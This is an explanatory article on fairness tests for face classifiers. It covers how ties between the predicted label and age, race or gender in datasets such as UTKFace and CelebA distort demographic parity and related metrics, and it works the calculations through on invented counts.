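# Fairness tests on face datasets when the label being predicted is tied to age, race or gender

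## What do fairness tests on face datasets measure?

A face classifier is a program that predicts one fixed attribute from a photograph of a face, such as whether the person is smiling, has blond hair or is over 35. A fairness test compares the classifier's predictions between groups, most often men and women, younger and older people, or people of different races. Such tests became common after audits of commercial products found that gender classifiers made fewer mistakes on men and on lighter-skinned faces. The best known of these audits is Gender Shades (2018).

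A fairness test requires photographs labeled with both the correct answer and the group of the person shown. Collecting them is slow and expensive, so most academic work relies on a few public datasets whose images are labeled for age, gender, race or visible features. Researchers choose one of these labels to predict and another to define the protected group, but the two are often correlated. For example, the men in a dataset may be older than the women, or nearly all the blond people may be women. The test result then depends on the photographs as well as on the classifier.

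### Four datasets

UTKFace contains images of faces aged 0 to 116. It has 23,705 images, according to *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods for training fairer models. Each file name records an age in years, one of two genders and one of five racial categories (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Others). AICIP, the research group that distributes the images, obtained these labels by running an age-estimation program called DEX and having a human annotator double-check the output. The age labels are therefore largely judgements of how old people look.

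CelebA is much bigger and doesn't give ages in years. Its home page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, from the MMLAB laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists 202,599 images of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes/no attributes such as "male", "young", "attractive" and "blond hair". *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014), which introduced the dataset, says only that a professional labelling company supplied the attributes. *Fairness GAN* (2018) quotes a fuller account, in which 50 paid participants aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, did the work over three months. "Young" in CelebA therefore means that someone aged 30 or under thought the face looked young. The labels also contain enough mistakes that a model in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) became more accurate after training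 on a cleaned version.

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* to address problems with collections like these. They point out that politicians may be older, and actors more attractive, than typical people, and that most existing datasets consist largely of White faces. They gathered 108,501 images, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and adjusted the number they drew from each country until seven race groups had roughly similar shares. Three crowd workers judged the race, gender and age group of each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers judged the image, and the researchers discarded it if those workers also disagreed. A model trained on the first round of labels then flagged doubtful cases for a manual check. FairFace is balanced on race, but Kärkkäinen and Joo do not claim to have balanced every combination of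 attributes, which they consider infeasible for photographs taken outside a laboratory.

To build the IMDB face dataset, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, in *IMDB-WIKI*, started from the profiles of the 100,000 most popular actors on the film website IMDb. They downloaded the actors' pictures, birth dates and genders, and computed each age from the birth date and the year of the photograph. The resulting dataset has 460,723 images of 20,284 celebrities. They do not guarantee that the ages are accurate, since timestamps can be wrong and a film still may show an actor some years before its listed date. They also trained DEX on the dataset, so errors in the IMDB ages may have carried over into UTKFace. Other researchers have since created "extreme splits" of the IMDB dataset, in which, for instance, all the women are young and all the men are older.

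### Building a test

Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, built a typical test on UTKFace. They took an image network pretrained on a large collection of everyday photographs and trained it to predict whether a person is 30 or older. To test fairness by gender, they compared the share of men and the share of women that it placed in the older class.

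The label to predict is usually called the target, Y, and the classifier's answer is the prediction, Ŷ. The label that divides people into groups is the sensitive attribute, S. When the target and the sensitive attribute each have two values, every image falls into one of four cells, which can differ greatly in size. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, used CelebA to predict blond hair, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They counted 1,749 images of blond men, under 1 percent of the dataset, and 28,234 of blond women.

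Gender in UTKFace and all 40 attributes in CelebA have two values. Age in years and race have more than two, so researchers divide ages into ranges or merge racial categories. For age on UTKFace, Sakata and Fukuchi split at 30, Mao and colleagues at 35, and *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) at 40. For race, a common choice is "white" against "non-white". Some tests keep more detail. *FairSplit* (2026), for example, sorts UTKFace faces into three age classes and compares three racial groups.

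No rule determines which label is the target and which is the sensitive attribute. Sakata and Fukuchi predict age and treat gender as the sensitive attribute. *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reverses these roles on the same dataset, predicting gender and grouping people into those under 35 and those 35 or older. CelebA's "young" attribute is also used in both roles. It is a target in one experiment in *FairSplit*, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and a sensitive attribute alongside "male" in *SHaSaM* (2026).

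Race can also be either the target or the sensitive attribute that defines the groups. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) predicts gender across racial groups on UTKFace and race across gender groups on FairFace. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) uses both setups on UTKFace.

The target in most fairness tests on face datasets is a stand-in for something people would need to predict. For example, "attractive" is one of the most popular targets on CelebA, though hardly anyone needs a program to decide whether a celebrity is attractive. *Fairness GAN* explicitly treats this label as a record of the labeller's opinion. LaChance and Fabris (2022), in *The 28 Computer Vision Datasets Used in Algorithmic Fairness Research*, list contrived prediction tasks and noisy data among the known weaknesses of popular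 fairness datasets. A stand-in can still be useful for comparing training methods, provided that what the methods do affects the score.

### The metrics, worked out on 200 faces

Fairness metrics are simple fractions, and one invented example can illustrate all the common ones. Suppose a classifier predicts whether each of 100 men and 100 women is over 35. "Over 35" is the positive class, though "positive" doesn't imply approval.

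| Cell | Faces | Classifier answers "over 35" | Classifier answers "35 or under" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 35 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Men 35 or under | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Women over 35 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Women 35 or under | 70 | 7 | 63 |

The base rate of a group is the share of its members who truly belong to the positive class:

P(Y = 1 | S = s)

The vertical bar means "among", so the expression is the share with Y = 1 among people in group s. Here the base rate is 60/100 = 0.60 for men and 30/100 = 0.30 for women, a base-rate gap of 0.30. This calculation does not use the classifier's answers.

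The true positive rate is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier labels positive, and the false positive rate is the share of truly negative people whom it wrongly labels positive:

TPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s)

FPR = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s)

The true positive rate is 57/60 = 0.95 among men and 24/30 = 0.80 among women. The false positive rate is 8/40 = 0.20 among men and 7/70 = 0.10 among women. These values are plausible for the task, since the ordinarily trained model in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation* reached a true positive rate of 0.89 and a false positive rate of 0.10 on UTKFace with the age cutoff at 40. True positive rates can be far lower for particular groups. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), a gender classifier trained on FairFace had a rate of 0.579 for women aged 60 to 69.

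**Demographic parity** holds when the classifier gives the positive answer equally often in both groups. The demographic parity gap, also called statistical parity difference, is the distance from that condition:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | S = men) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = women)|

The classifier labels 57 + 8 = 65 of the 100 men "over 35", and 24 + 7 = 31 of the 100 women. The gap is 0.65 − 0.31 = 0.34. With more than two groups, Tang and colleagues subtract the lowest group's rate from the highest. The formula does not include the true label Y, so the metric treats a man of 50 and a man of 20 the same if the classifier labels both "over 35". Mao and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their experiments for this reason.

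**Equal opportunity** brings the true label back in, but only for people in the positive class. It requires equal true positive rates, and its gap is

|TPR for men − TPR for women| = |0.95 − 0.80| = 0.15

An older woman is thus more likely than an older man to have the classifier take her for someone of 35 or under.

**Equalized odds** requires equal false positive rates as well. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the two differences:

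max(|0.95 − 0.80|, |0.20 − 0.10|) = 0.15

Han and colleagues trace demographic parity to Dwork and colleagues (2012), and both equal opportunity and equalized odds to Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016). These conditions are standard, but papers differ in how they turn them into a single number. Mao and colleagues take the maximum of the two differences, as above, while Tang and colleagues take the average, which is 0.125 for the same 200 faces. Readers comparing equalized odds figures across papers have to check which version each used, because the average never exceeds the maximum and is often well below it.

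**Accuracy difference** compares how often the classifier is right, whatever kind of mistake it makes:

|P(Ŷ = Y | S = men) − P(Ŷ = Y | S = women)|

The classifier is right about 57 + 32 = 89 of the men and 24 + 63 = 87 of the women, so the difference in accuracy is 0.02. Kärkkäinen and Joo used a variant of this measure to compare seven race groups. They took the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' accuracies and reported the largest value over all pairs.

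The gaps of 0.34, 0.15 and 0.02 are all correctly calculated from the same set of answers. The accuracy gap is only 0.02 because the classifier misses more of the older women but wrongly labels more of the younger men as "over 35", and these mistakes offset one another. Equalized odds shows that the classifier answers "over 35" more often for men than for women in both age groups. Demographic parity also reflects this tendency, but combines it with something else.

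### An age classifier that never errs

If the classifier in the table were replaced with a perfect one, it would label exactly the 60 older men and the 30 older women "over 35". Both true positive rates would be 1, both false positive rates would be 0, and the gaps in equal opportunity, equalized odds and accuracy would all be 0. The demographic parity gap would only drop from 0.34 to 0.30, which is the base-rate gap. To close it, the classifier would have to make mistakes, for example by labelling 30 of the 60 older men "35 or under".

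UTKFace has a milder version of the imbalance in the invented table. Mao and colleagues count 5,502 men over 35 out of 12,391 (44 percent) and 3,096 women over 35 out of 11,314 (27 percent). This statistical dependence between the target, age class, and the sensitive attribute, gender, can be called "label-group association". A classifier that got every face's age class right would label men "over 35" more often than women by 17 percentage points, and a fairness test based on demographic parity would count that gap as unfairness.

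Something similar seems to happen when models predict gender and the groups are defined by age. On UTKFace, the method of Tang and colleagues classified 97.7 percent of faces correctly. Their averaged version of the equalized odds gap was 0.9 points, while the demographic parity gap was 18.2 points. They ran five other models on the same task, including an ordinary network with no fairness training, and those models had parity gaps between 18.6 and 20.3 points. Either all six models treat younger and older people very differently in a way that hardly affects their error rates, or most of the parity gap comes from who is in the photographs.

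## Why are labels and groups tied together in face datasets?

In UTKFace, a larger share of men than women are over 35. An imbalance like this can enter a dataset when casting directors, photographers and search engines determine whose face is available, or when annotators or programs label the faces. It can also reflect a real difference between the groups that exists outside the dataset. Some researchers create an imbalance deliberately to test how it affects a classifier. Each cause needs a different remedy, but the number of images for each combination of label and group isn't enough to identify the cause.

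### Who gets photographed

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared the ages of women and men in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from the web, including several collections that fairness researchers use. Women were younger than men in all of these collections.

| Collection | Images | Women younger by |
|---|---|---|
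| IMDb celebrities | 451,562 | 6.5 years |
| The same celebrities on Wikipedia | 57,972 | 3.27 years |
| CACD (celebrities in Google Images) | 149,889 | 5.35 years |
| UTKFace | 24,106 | 5.12 years |

Women and men differ in age more than the averages suggest. On IMDb, the most common age is in the 20s for women and 40 for men. When researchers later sorted a cleaned version of the IMDB dataset into extreme splits, they got 36,004 images of young women and older men, but only 16,800 of older women and young men.

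In US census data, Guilbeault and colleagues found no clear gap between the ages of working women and working men in any year since 2009, and women in the United States outlive men. The contrast with photographs is sharpest in sales, where women were older than men in every census year examined, but the men are older in Google's pictures of sales occupations. The age gap in the photographs therefore seems to come mainly from who gets pictured.

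However, the workforce as a whole may be the wrong comparison for IMDb. If studios hire young women and keep employing older men, IMDb represents working actors accurately, and the selection happens at casting and carries over into the dataset. For a test meant to apply to the general public, it hardly matters at which stage older women were left out.

Web searches can also tie labels to groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo list UTKFace's sources as the web and two earlier datasets, MORPH and CACD, and they criticise searching for phrases such as "Asian boy". Such a phrase specifies race, gender and rough age at once. The number of images for each combination then depends partly on which phrases the collectors typed and how many pictures the search engine returned.

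Computer-generated faces can also tie labels to groups. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) had eight image generators produce 56,000 faces for *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*. For six of the generators, over 80 percent of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old. Asking for a sad or fearful person shifted the results towards White, middle-aged men. If someone tested an emotion classifier on such images, the emotion labels would already be tied to gender, age and race.

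Published summaries of face datasets often don't show these ties. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) has one of the more useful comparisons, in which women make up 58.1 percent of CelebA, 47.8 percent of UTKFace and 22.5 percent of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older dataset of news photographs. People with lighter skin make up 85.8 percent of CelebA and 64.4 percent of UTKFace. People aged 20 to 30 make up a third of UTKFace, and children under 4 make up 8.8 percent.

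These figures cover one label at a time, so they can't show whether two labels are associated. A dataset could be half female and half over 35 and contain no women over 35. UTKFace is well balanced on gender, but its older faces are mostly male, which shows up only in the counts for each combination of age and gender.

Dataset collectors can avoid tying two labels together by balancing the sample, although balancing every combination of attributes is much harder. In *MiVOLO*, Kuprashevich and Tolstykh (2023) sampled people from a large general photo collection and balanced men and women within each five-year age group. The resulting dataset has 84,192 people and is imbalanced only at the oldest ages, where photographs are scarce.

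### How the labels are made

Labeling can tie labels to groups even when the photographs are representative. Age is especially hard to judge. To check their annotators, Kuprashevich and Tolstykh mixed 3,000 celebrity photographs with known ages into the annotators' work. The annotators were off by 7.22 years on average, the best of them by 4.54, and errors grew with the age of the person shown. For one photograph of the actress Marcia Cross at 53, 43 annotators were off by an average of 16 years because she looked so young.

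The effect of such errors depends on whether they are equally common in both groups. Suppose labellers put a share e of people on the wrong side of the age cutoff, in both directions and for both sexes. If the true share of older people in a group is p, the recorded share is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If labellers make errors at the same rate e for both genders and both labels, this multiplies the base-rate gap between men and women by 1 − 2e. With 10 percent errors, a true gap of 0.30 becomes 0.24. Unequal errors can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are over 35, and the labellers' only errors are to mark 10 of the older women as younger. The recorded base rates are then 0.40 for men and 0.30 for women.

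Programs that estimate age make mistakes too. DEX produced the initial labels in UTKFace, and Kuprashevich and Tolstykh report that its average error is 13.1 years on AgeDB, a set of photographs of celebrities aged 1 to 101. Merler and colleagues used DEX on about a million Flickr faces but conceded that it was unlikely to be fair because its training data was narrow. It was trained on celebrities from IMDb and Wikipedia, among whom women are younger than men. When a face's age is hard to tell, a program's estimate tends to fall near the typical age of similar faces in its training data, which would make DEX's estimates too low for women.

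Part of the 5.12-year gap in UTKFace could therefore come from the estimator. It is unclear how much, because human annotators double-checked the output and may have corrected much of it. Guilbeault and colleagues treat the UTKFace ages as computer estimates in their text but as ground truth in a figure caption. Measuring the estimator's contribution to the gap would require a sample of UTKFace faces with known birth dates.

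Kärkkäinen and Joo report that the error rates of a model trained on FairFace vary a great deal by group. They compared its predictions with crowd workers' labels for three outside collections of photographs. The model's race labels matched the workers' for 93 percent of White faces, 38 percent of Southeast Asian faces and 25 percent of Latino faces. Its gender labels matched for 97.5 percent of people aged 30 to 49 but only 83 percent of children under 10.

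Some of this disagreement may come from the workers' errors rather than the model's. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to judge race from faces. The raters were 89 to 97 percent accurate on White, Black and Asian faces, but they often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Such confusion also limits FairFace's model-assisted check, because any mistake the model shared with the workers stayed in the dataset.

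The FairFace model predicted the right age group for 55 percent of women and 53 percent of men. But a model can be equally accurate for women and men and still produce age labels that are tied to gender, if it underestimates women's ages as often as it overestimates men's.

Vague labels are a different problem because they may have no correct answer to measure errors against. Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, looked through examples of 26 CelebA attributes and noticed that the men labelled "young" looked much older than the women labelled "young". They show three "young" men who appear older than three "not young" women. The annotators seem to have applied a stricter standard to women.

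This double standard narrows the gap created by the selection of younger actresses. According to figures from Ramaswamy and colleagues, about 88 percent of the women in CelebA and 63 percent of the men are labelled "young". If the annotators had judged both sexes by the male standard, they would have labelled more of the women young, and the gap would be wider than 25 points.

The label "young" also means different things in different datasets. In CelebA, 78 percent of faces are labeled "young". In CelebV-HQ, a collection of celebrity videos that Guilbeault and colleagues examined, only 33 percent of women and 20 percent of men are. When Merler and colleagues fitted CelebA into a table of age groups, they matched "young" to ages 45 and under. In *Leveraging vision-language models for fair facial attribute classification*, Zhang and Chunara (2024) judged the label too ambiguous to define a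 sensitive attribute.

Besides "young", Ramaswamy and colleagues found five more attributes whose labelling standard seemed to depend on gender: "attractive", "arched eyebrows", "bushy eyebrows", "pointy nose" and "receding hairline". Another six, including "big lips" and "straight hair", seemed inconsistently labelled regardless of gender. They considered the remaining 14 reasonably reliable. They judged this by eye, and a more systematic check was less favourable. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, two annotators independently labelled the same images and agreed at least 95 percent of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. Their agreement on "high cheekbones", one of those 14, was no better than chance.

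That study also used 5,068 faces that appear in CelebA more than once. Between 10 and 860 of them, or up to one in six, had contradictory labels, depending on the attribute. Errors can also be more common for one label than for its opposite. About 20 percent of the "mouth slightly open" labels were wrong, compared with only 2 percent of the closed-mouth labels. Among images labeled as showing a beard, the estimated error rate was as high as 40 percent. Most of those images presumably show men, so the errors would make men appear bearded more often than they are and exaggerate a real difference between men and women.

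### Real differences between groups

Some ties would appear even in a random sample with perfect labels. Men grow beards, and their hairlines recede more often. Far more women than men wear lipstick and earrings. The table below shows how large such differences are in CelebA. The first two columns of figures come from Ramaswamy and colleagues. The last two are calculated from the first two and the share of women in CelebA, which Merler and colleagues report.

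| Attribute | Share of all images | Who has the attribute | Rate among women | Rate among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | 14.9% | 94% women | 24% | 2% |
| Arched eyebrows | 26.6% | 92% women | 42% | 5% |
| Attractive | 51.4% | 77% women | 68% | 28% |
| Young | 77.9% | 66% women | 88% | 63% |
| Black hair | 23.9% | 52% men | 20% | 30% |
| Receding hairline | 8.0% | 62% men | 5% | 12% |
| Chubby | 5.8% | 88% men | 1% | 12% |

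The third column, which Ramaswamy and colleagues call "skew", is easy to misread because men are only 42 percent of the dataset. An attribute with no tie to gender would have a skew of 58 percent towards women. Black hair is 1.5 times as common among men as among women, even though men are only 52 percent of the black-haired people.

In *Partition-and-Debias*, Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) calculated, for each CelebA attribute, how often every other attribute occurred among the images with it and among the images without it. They concluded that most of the attributes are tied to others, and that groups of tied attributes tend to occur together. Of the faces labelled "young", 43.75 percent were also labelled female, attractive and wearing lipstick, and 58.28 percent had at least two of those three labels. The "old" faces showed the reverse pattern. Their measure has the same weakness as skew,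 since a common attribute will accompany almost anything, but this can't explain differences as large as those in the table.

A real difference between groups can have social rather than biological causes. Blond hair is about twelve times as common among the women in CelebA as among the men, and biology would not produce such a ratio. Hair dye and casting are more likely explanations, and labellers may also describe short hair differently from long hair. A link that depends on fashion could be much weaker in another country or decade.

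Make-up ties gender to apparent age. Merler and colleagues summarise an experiment on facial contrast, meaning how much the lips, eyes and eyebrows stand out from the surrounding skin. This contrast declines with age. Viewers judged high-contrast faces to be younger, and judged a face younger when the experimenters raised its contrast. Lipstick and eye make-up have much the same effect. If women wear more make-up than men, annotators will judge them to be younger than men of the same age. Whether this is an error depends on whether the label is supposed to record actual or apparent age.

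### Ties that researchers plant

Researchers who study how classifiers exploit shortcuts often create a tie themselves because they need to know its strength. For their Modified IMDB dataset, Li and colleagues chose 20,000 training images in which most of the young people were women and most of the older people were men. They then used an image-editing model to add glasses, so that most young people wore them and most older people did not. In one version 95 percent of the images followed the pattern, and in another 99 percent did. The 1,617 test images did not follow it. An ordinary network trained to tell young from old was right 74 percent of the time with the 95 percent version and 67 percent of the time with the 99 percent version.

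To vary how strongly an attribute was tied to gender, Ramaswamy and colleagues cut the CelebA training images down to three sets of equal size, in which 50, 70 or 90 percent of the people with the target attribute came from one gender. Overall, the classifiers did worse on accuracy and on every fairness measure as the imbalance grew.

In both experiments, the test images came from a separate set without the planted tie, so a drop in the score must come from what the classifier learned. Some researchers also plant ties in the test images, as in IMDB's extreme splits, and their scores are much harder to interpret.

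Planted ties are usually far stronger than natural ones. One way to compare them is the correlation coefficient. For two yes/no labels, it is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 or −1 when each determines the other. If half the people in Modified IMDB are young and 95 percent of each age class follows the pattern, the coefficient for age and gender is 0.90, ignoring the sign. Zhang and Chunara report only 0.12 for the same pair in UTKFace, and less than 0.07 for race with gender or age. They report 0.49 for blond hair and gender in CelebA.

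The cell counts that Mao and colleagues published for the same datasets give different values, 0.18 for age and gender in UTKFace and 0.30 for blond hair and gender in CelebA. It isn't clear why. The counts are safer to rely on because anyone can redo the calculation. The planted tie is much stronger than any tie in UTKFace by either set of figures.

### Common cause, selection and direct effect

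Statisticians draw the possible reasons for an association as diagrams in which an arrow means "influences". Three basic diagrams cover most of the cases above. Each can produce exactly the same counts, such as those for the 200 invented faces from earlier, where the labels put 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women over 35.

**A common cause** is a third factor that influences both the group and the label:

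gender ← source of the image → age

Suppose the 200 faces came from two archives. The first contains business portraits of 80 men and 20 women, and 70 percent of each sex (56 men and 14 women) are over 35. The second contains advertising photographs of 20 men and 80 women, and 20 percent of each sex (4 men and 16 women) are over 35. Age and gender are unrelated within each archive, but they are tied in the combined set, where 60 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are over 35.

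**Selection** occurs when the group and the label both influence whether a person ends up in the dataset:

gender → included in the dataset ← age

The same tie can arise in a town where age and gender are unrelated, with 1,000 people in each combination of age group and gender. If a collector finds photographs of 6 percent of the older men, 4 percent of the younger men, 3 percent of the older women and 7 percent of the younger women, the dataset again contains 60, 40, 30 and 70 people. This time, there is no third factor, such as the archive, that the collector could hold fixed to remove the tie. To remove it, the collector would need to know the four inclusion rates, which the dataset doesn't contain, and give more weight to people who were less likely to be included.

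**A direct effect** is an arrow from the group to the label, possibly with intermediate steps:

gender → make-up → looks over 35

Suppose that 60 people in each group are over 35, but half of the women over 35 wear make-up that leads annotators to label them as under 35. The recorded counts are again the same. If the label is meant to record apparent age, the labels need no correction, and a new random sample from the same population would show the same tie between label and gender.

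Only the common cause is confounding in the strict statistical sense, where an outside factor influences both things being compared and so makes them look connected. Statisticians call the second case selection bias, and the third is an effect of gender in that society. In fairness testing, people also use "confounding" more loosely, for any association between label and group that prevents them from attributing a measured gap to the classifier's treatment of the group. All three cases fit this looser sense, because in each one a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would answer "over 35" for twice as many men as women.

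Most ties that researchers deliberately create are an extreme form of selection. In the split of IMDB that has only young women and older men, the inclusion rate for young men and older women is zero. The tie between glasses and age in Modified IMDB is a direct effect, since Li and colleagues added the glasses according to the person's age.

All of the diagrams fit the four counts equally well, so no statistical test on those counts can tell them apart. That takes evidence from outside the table, such as birth dates, a census or records of where each image came from. For age and gender in celebrity photographs, the census comparison favours selection. Women live longer than men, so a direct effect of sex on age in the population would make the women older, but the women in the photographs are younger. The cause is harder to identify in UTKFace, because it combines several sources, in at least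 one of which the women are younger than the men, and because DEX may have skewed the ages. The labels don't include the source of each image, so a researcher who has only the labels can't check whether the tie disappears within each source.

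## What demographic parity gap would a perfect classifier show?

The effect of a tie between label and group on a demographic parity score can be calculated from the cell counts alone, even when the cause of the tie is hard to establish. As the example of 200 invented faces showed, a perfect classifier's parity gap equals the base-rate gap, so when base rates differ, only a classifier that makes mistakes can have a parity gap of zero. Real classifiers always make mistakes, which can widen or narrow the gap. A little algebra separates the effect of the mistakes from the effect of the data.

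### Splitting a parity gap into three parts

Call the men group 1 and the women group 2. Let p₁ and p₂ be their base rates, T₁ and T₂ their true positive rates, and F₁ and F₂ their false positive rates. The positive answers within a group go partly to people who belong to the positive class and partly to people who don't. The share of men with a positive answer is therefore

R₁ = p₁T₁ + (1 − p₁)F₁

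and the same formula with the subscript 2 gives R₂ for the women. To compare them, it helps to know that a difference between two products can be rewritten using means, which a bar denotes here:

a₁b₁ − a₂b₂ = b̄(a₁ − a₂) + ā(b₁ − b₂)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. Applying the rule to each half of R₁ − R₂ gives

p₁T₁ − p₂T₂ = T̄(p₁ − p₂) + p̄(T₁ − T₂)

(1 − p₁)F₁ − (1 − p₂)F₂ = −F̄(p₁ − p₂) + (1 − p̄)(F₁ − F₂)

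and adding the two lines gives the full split:

R₁ − R₂ = (T̄ − F̄)(p₁ − p₂) + p̄(T₁ − T₂) + (1 − p̄)(F₁ − F₂)

The formula is exact for any yes/no classifier and any two groups. The parity gap is the absolute value of R₁ − R₂.

**The base-rate part**, (T̄ − F̄)(p₁ − p₂), is the base-rate gap multiplied by T̄ − F̄, which measures how well the classifier tells the two classes apart. T̄ − F̄ is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for a coin flip. This part remains even if the classifier has identical error rates for men and women.

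**The true-positive part**, p̄(T₁ − T₂), arises when the classifier correctly identifies a larger share of the positives in one group than in the other. It is weighted by the mean base rate, p̄, so it contributes little to the gap when positives are rare.

**The false-positive part**, (1 − p̄)(F₁ − F₂), comes from the classifier wrongly giving the positive answer more often in one group. It has the larger weight when the positive class is rare.

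For the 200 invented faces, the base rates were 0.60 and 0.30, the true positive rates 0.95 and 0.80, and the false positive rates 0.20 and 0.10. The parity gap of 0.34 splits as follows:

(0.875 − 0.15) × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.15 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.2175 + 0.0675 + 0.055

Of the parity gap of 0.34, the difference in base rates accounts for 0.2175, or almost two thirds, and unequal error rates account for the other 0.1225. Subtracting the base-rate gap of 0.30 from the parity gap leaves only 0.04, which misses most of the effect of unequal error rates. The subtraction falls short because the classifier's mistakes blur the difference between the classes, which shrinks the base-rate part from 0.30 to 0.2175.

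The parts can also cancel. If the otherwise perfect age classifier mislabels 30 of the 60 older men, the base-rate part is 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225 and the true-positive part is 0.45 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.225. The parity gap is then zero, although the classifier misses half of the older men and none of the older women.

Using means is a convention. If the base-rate part used the men's error rates and the other two parts used the women's base rate as the weight, the 0.34 would split into 0.225 for the base-rate part and 0.115 for the other two combined. Swapping the groups gives 0.21 and 0.13. The choice makes little difference here, but it matters more when a classifier's error rates differ greatly between groups.

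*Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), a survey of methods for making classifiers fairer, gives a more general formula that uses the same means. The formula separates "explained" from illegal discrimination. In salary decisions, for example, a difference in working hours between men and women can be a legitimate reason for a difference in pay, but being a husband or a wife is not. For each value of the legitimate attribute, the formula multiplies the difference in how common that value is in the two groups by the mean rate of positive decisions at that value. The sum of these products is the explained part of the total difference, and the rest counts as illegal. If the legitimate attribute is the true label, the explained part is exactly (T̄ − F̄)(p₁ − p₂).

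For most face classifiers, a difference in true labels seems a legitimate reason for predictions to differ between groups. A program that detects blond hair should answer "blond" more often for women if more of the women are blond. Žliobaitė (2015) writes in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* that predictions may differ between groups only as much as non-protected characteristics justify, and warns that working out how much they justify is very hard. On face datasets, the justification is weaker when the labels are biased. Annotators seem to have applied a stricter standard of "young" to the women in CelebA, and the split would count the effect of that double standard as part of the base rates.

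### Age and gender in UTKFace

On UTKFace with the age cutoff at 35, a perfect classifier would show a demographic parity gap of 17.0 percentage points, based on Mao and colleagues' cell counts. The gap is the same on their test set because they kept the dataset's proportions when they drew the test images.

A less accurate classifier can have a smaller demographic parity gap than a perfect one. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 percent of the older faces and wrongly labels 20 percent of the younger ones "over 35", with the same rates for men and women. Its parity gap is (0.80 − 0.20) × 17.0 = 10.2 points. This accuracy is realistic, since the models Mao and colleagues tested on this task reached a weighted accuracy of about 0.78 to 0.81. Labelling each face by coin flip would give an expected gap of zero. Ranked by demographic parity, the coin flip would come first and the perfect classifier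 last, although each of the three has equal error rates for men and women.

In the same counts, men make up 64.0 percent of the faces over 35 (5,502 of 8,598) and 45.6 percent of the others (6,889 of 15,107), so a perfect gender classifier would show a parity gap of 18.4 points between the age groups. Tang and colleagues tested six models on this task, and all had gaps within about two points of that figure, although the groups differ slightly because Tang and colleagues count people aged exactly 35 as older. Nearly all of the measured gap comes from the different shares of men in the two age groups.

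Readers can often reach a similar conclusion without any cell counts. In the three-part formula, the true-positive and false-positive parts together are a weighted average of the two error-rate differences. A weighted average can't be larger than the larger of its ingredients, which in this case is the equalized odds gap. It follows that

size of the base-rate part ≥ parity gap − equalized odds gap

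Tang and colleagues' method had a parity gap of 18.2 points. Its two error-rate differences averaged 0.9 points, so neither can exceed 1.8 points, and at least 18.2 − 1.8 = 16.4 points of the parity gap must come from base rates. Readers can do this check for any paper that publishes both metrics, provided its equalized odds gap is the larger of the two error-rate differences or they convert it, as above.

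### The cost of closing the gap

A classifier can have a smaller parity gap than a perfect one only by making errors, and there is a minimum amount of error it needs. Let E₁ and E₂ be the error rates in the two groups, meaning the shares of men and women whom the classifier labels wrongly. Each false positive adds one person to the positive answers and each false negative removes one. The share of positive answers in a group therefore differs from the base rate by false positives minus false negatives, while the error rate is false positives plus false negatives. This means that

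|R₁ − p₁| ≤ E₁ and |R₂ − p₂| ≤ E₂

The base-rate gap can be written as a chain of three steps:

p₁ − p₂ = (p₁ − R₁) + (R₁ − R₂) + (R₂ − p₂)

The size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, so the base-rate gap is no larger than E₁ + parity gap + E₂. Rearranging gives the bound:

E₁ + E₂ ≥ base-rate gap − parity gap

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved this result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* by essentially the same argument. Their main theorem shows that under exact demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group must have an error rate of half that gap or more. A corollary extends the theorem to classifiers with a nonzero parity gap.

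No general bound of this form could be stricter, because some classifiers meet it exactly. In Zhao and Gordon's example, the target coincides with the group. This would happen when predicting "over 35" if all the men were older and all the women were younger, making the base-rate gap 1. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer then has a parity gap of 0 but is wrong about everyone in one group. The age classifier that mislabels 30 of the 60 older men also meets the bound exactly, with error rates of 0.30 for men and 0 for women.

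The bound adds up the groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. Zhao and Gordon point out that a classifier's overall error can therefore stay low if most of the mistakes fall on a small group. Training for both parity and high overall accuracy favors classifiers that concentrate their errors in that group.

How much the bound matters depends on the classifier's initial accuracy. Zhao and Gordon tested the bound on Adult, a dataset of census records in which 31.0 percent of men and 11.3 percent of women earn at least $50,000 a year. They trained an ordinary network to predict who earns that much and compared it with networks trained against an adversary, a second network that learns to guess a person's gender from the income predictor's internal features. Giving the adversary more weight pushes the income predictor to remove information about gender from those features.

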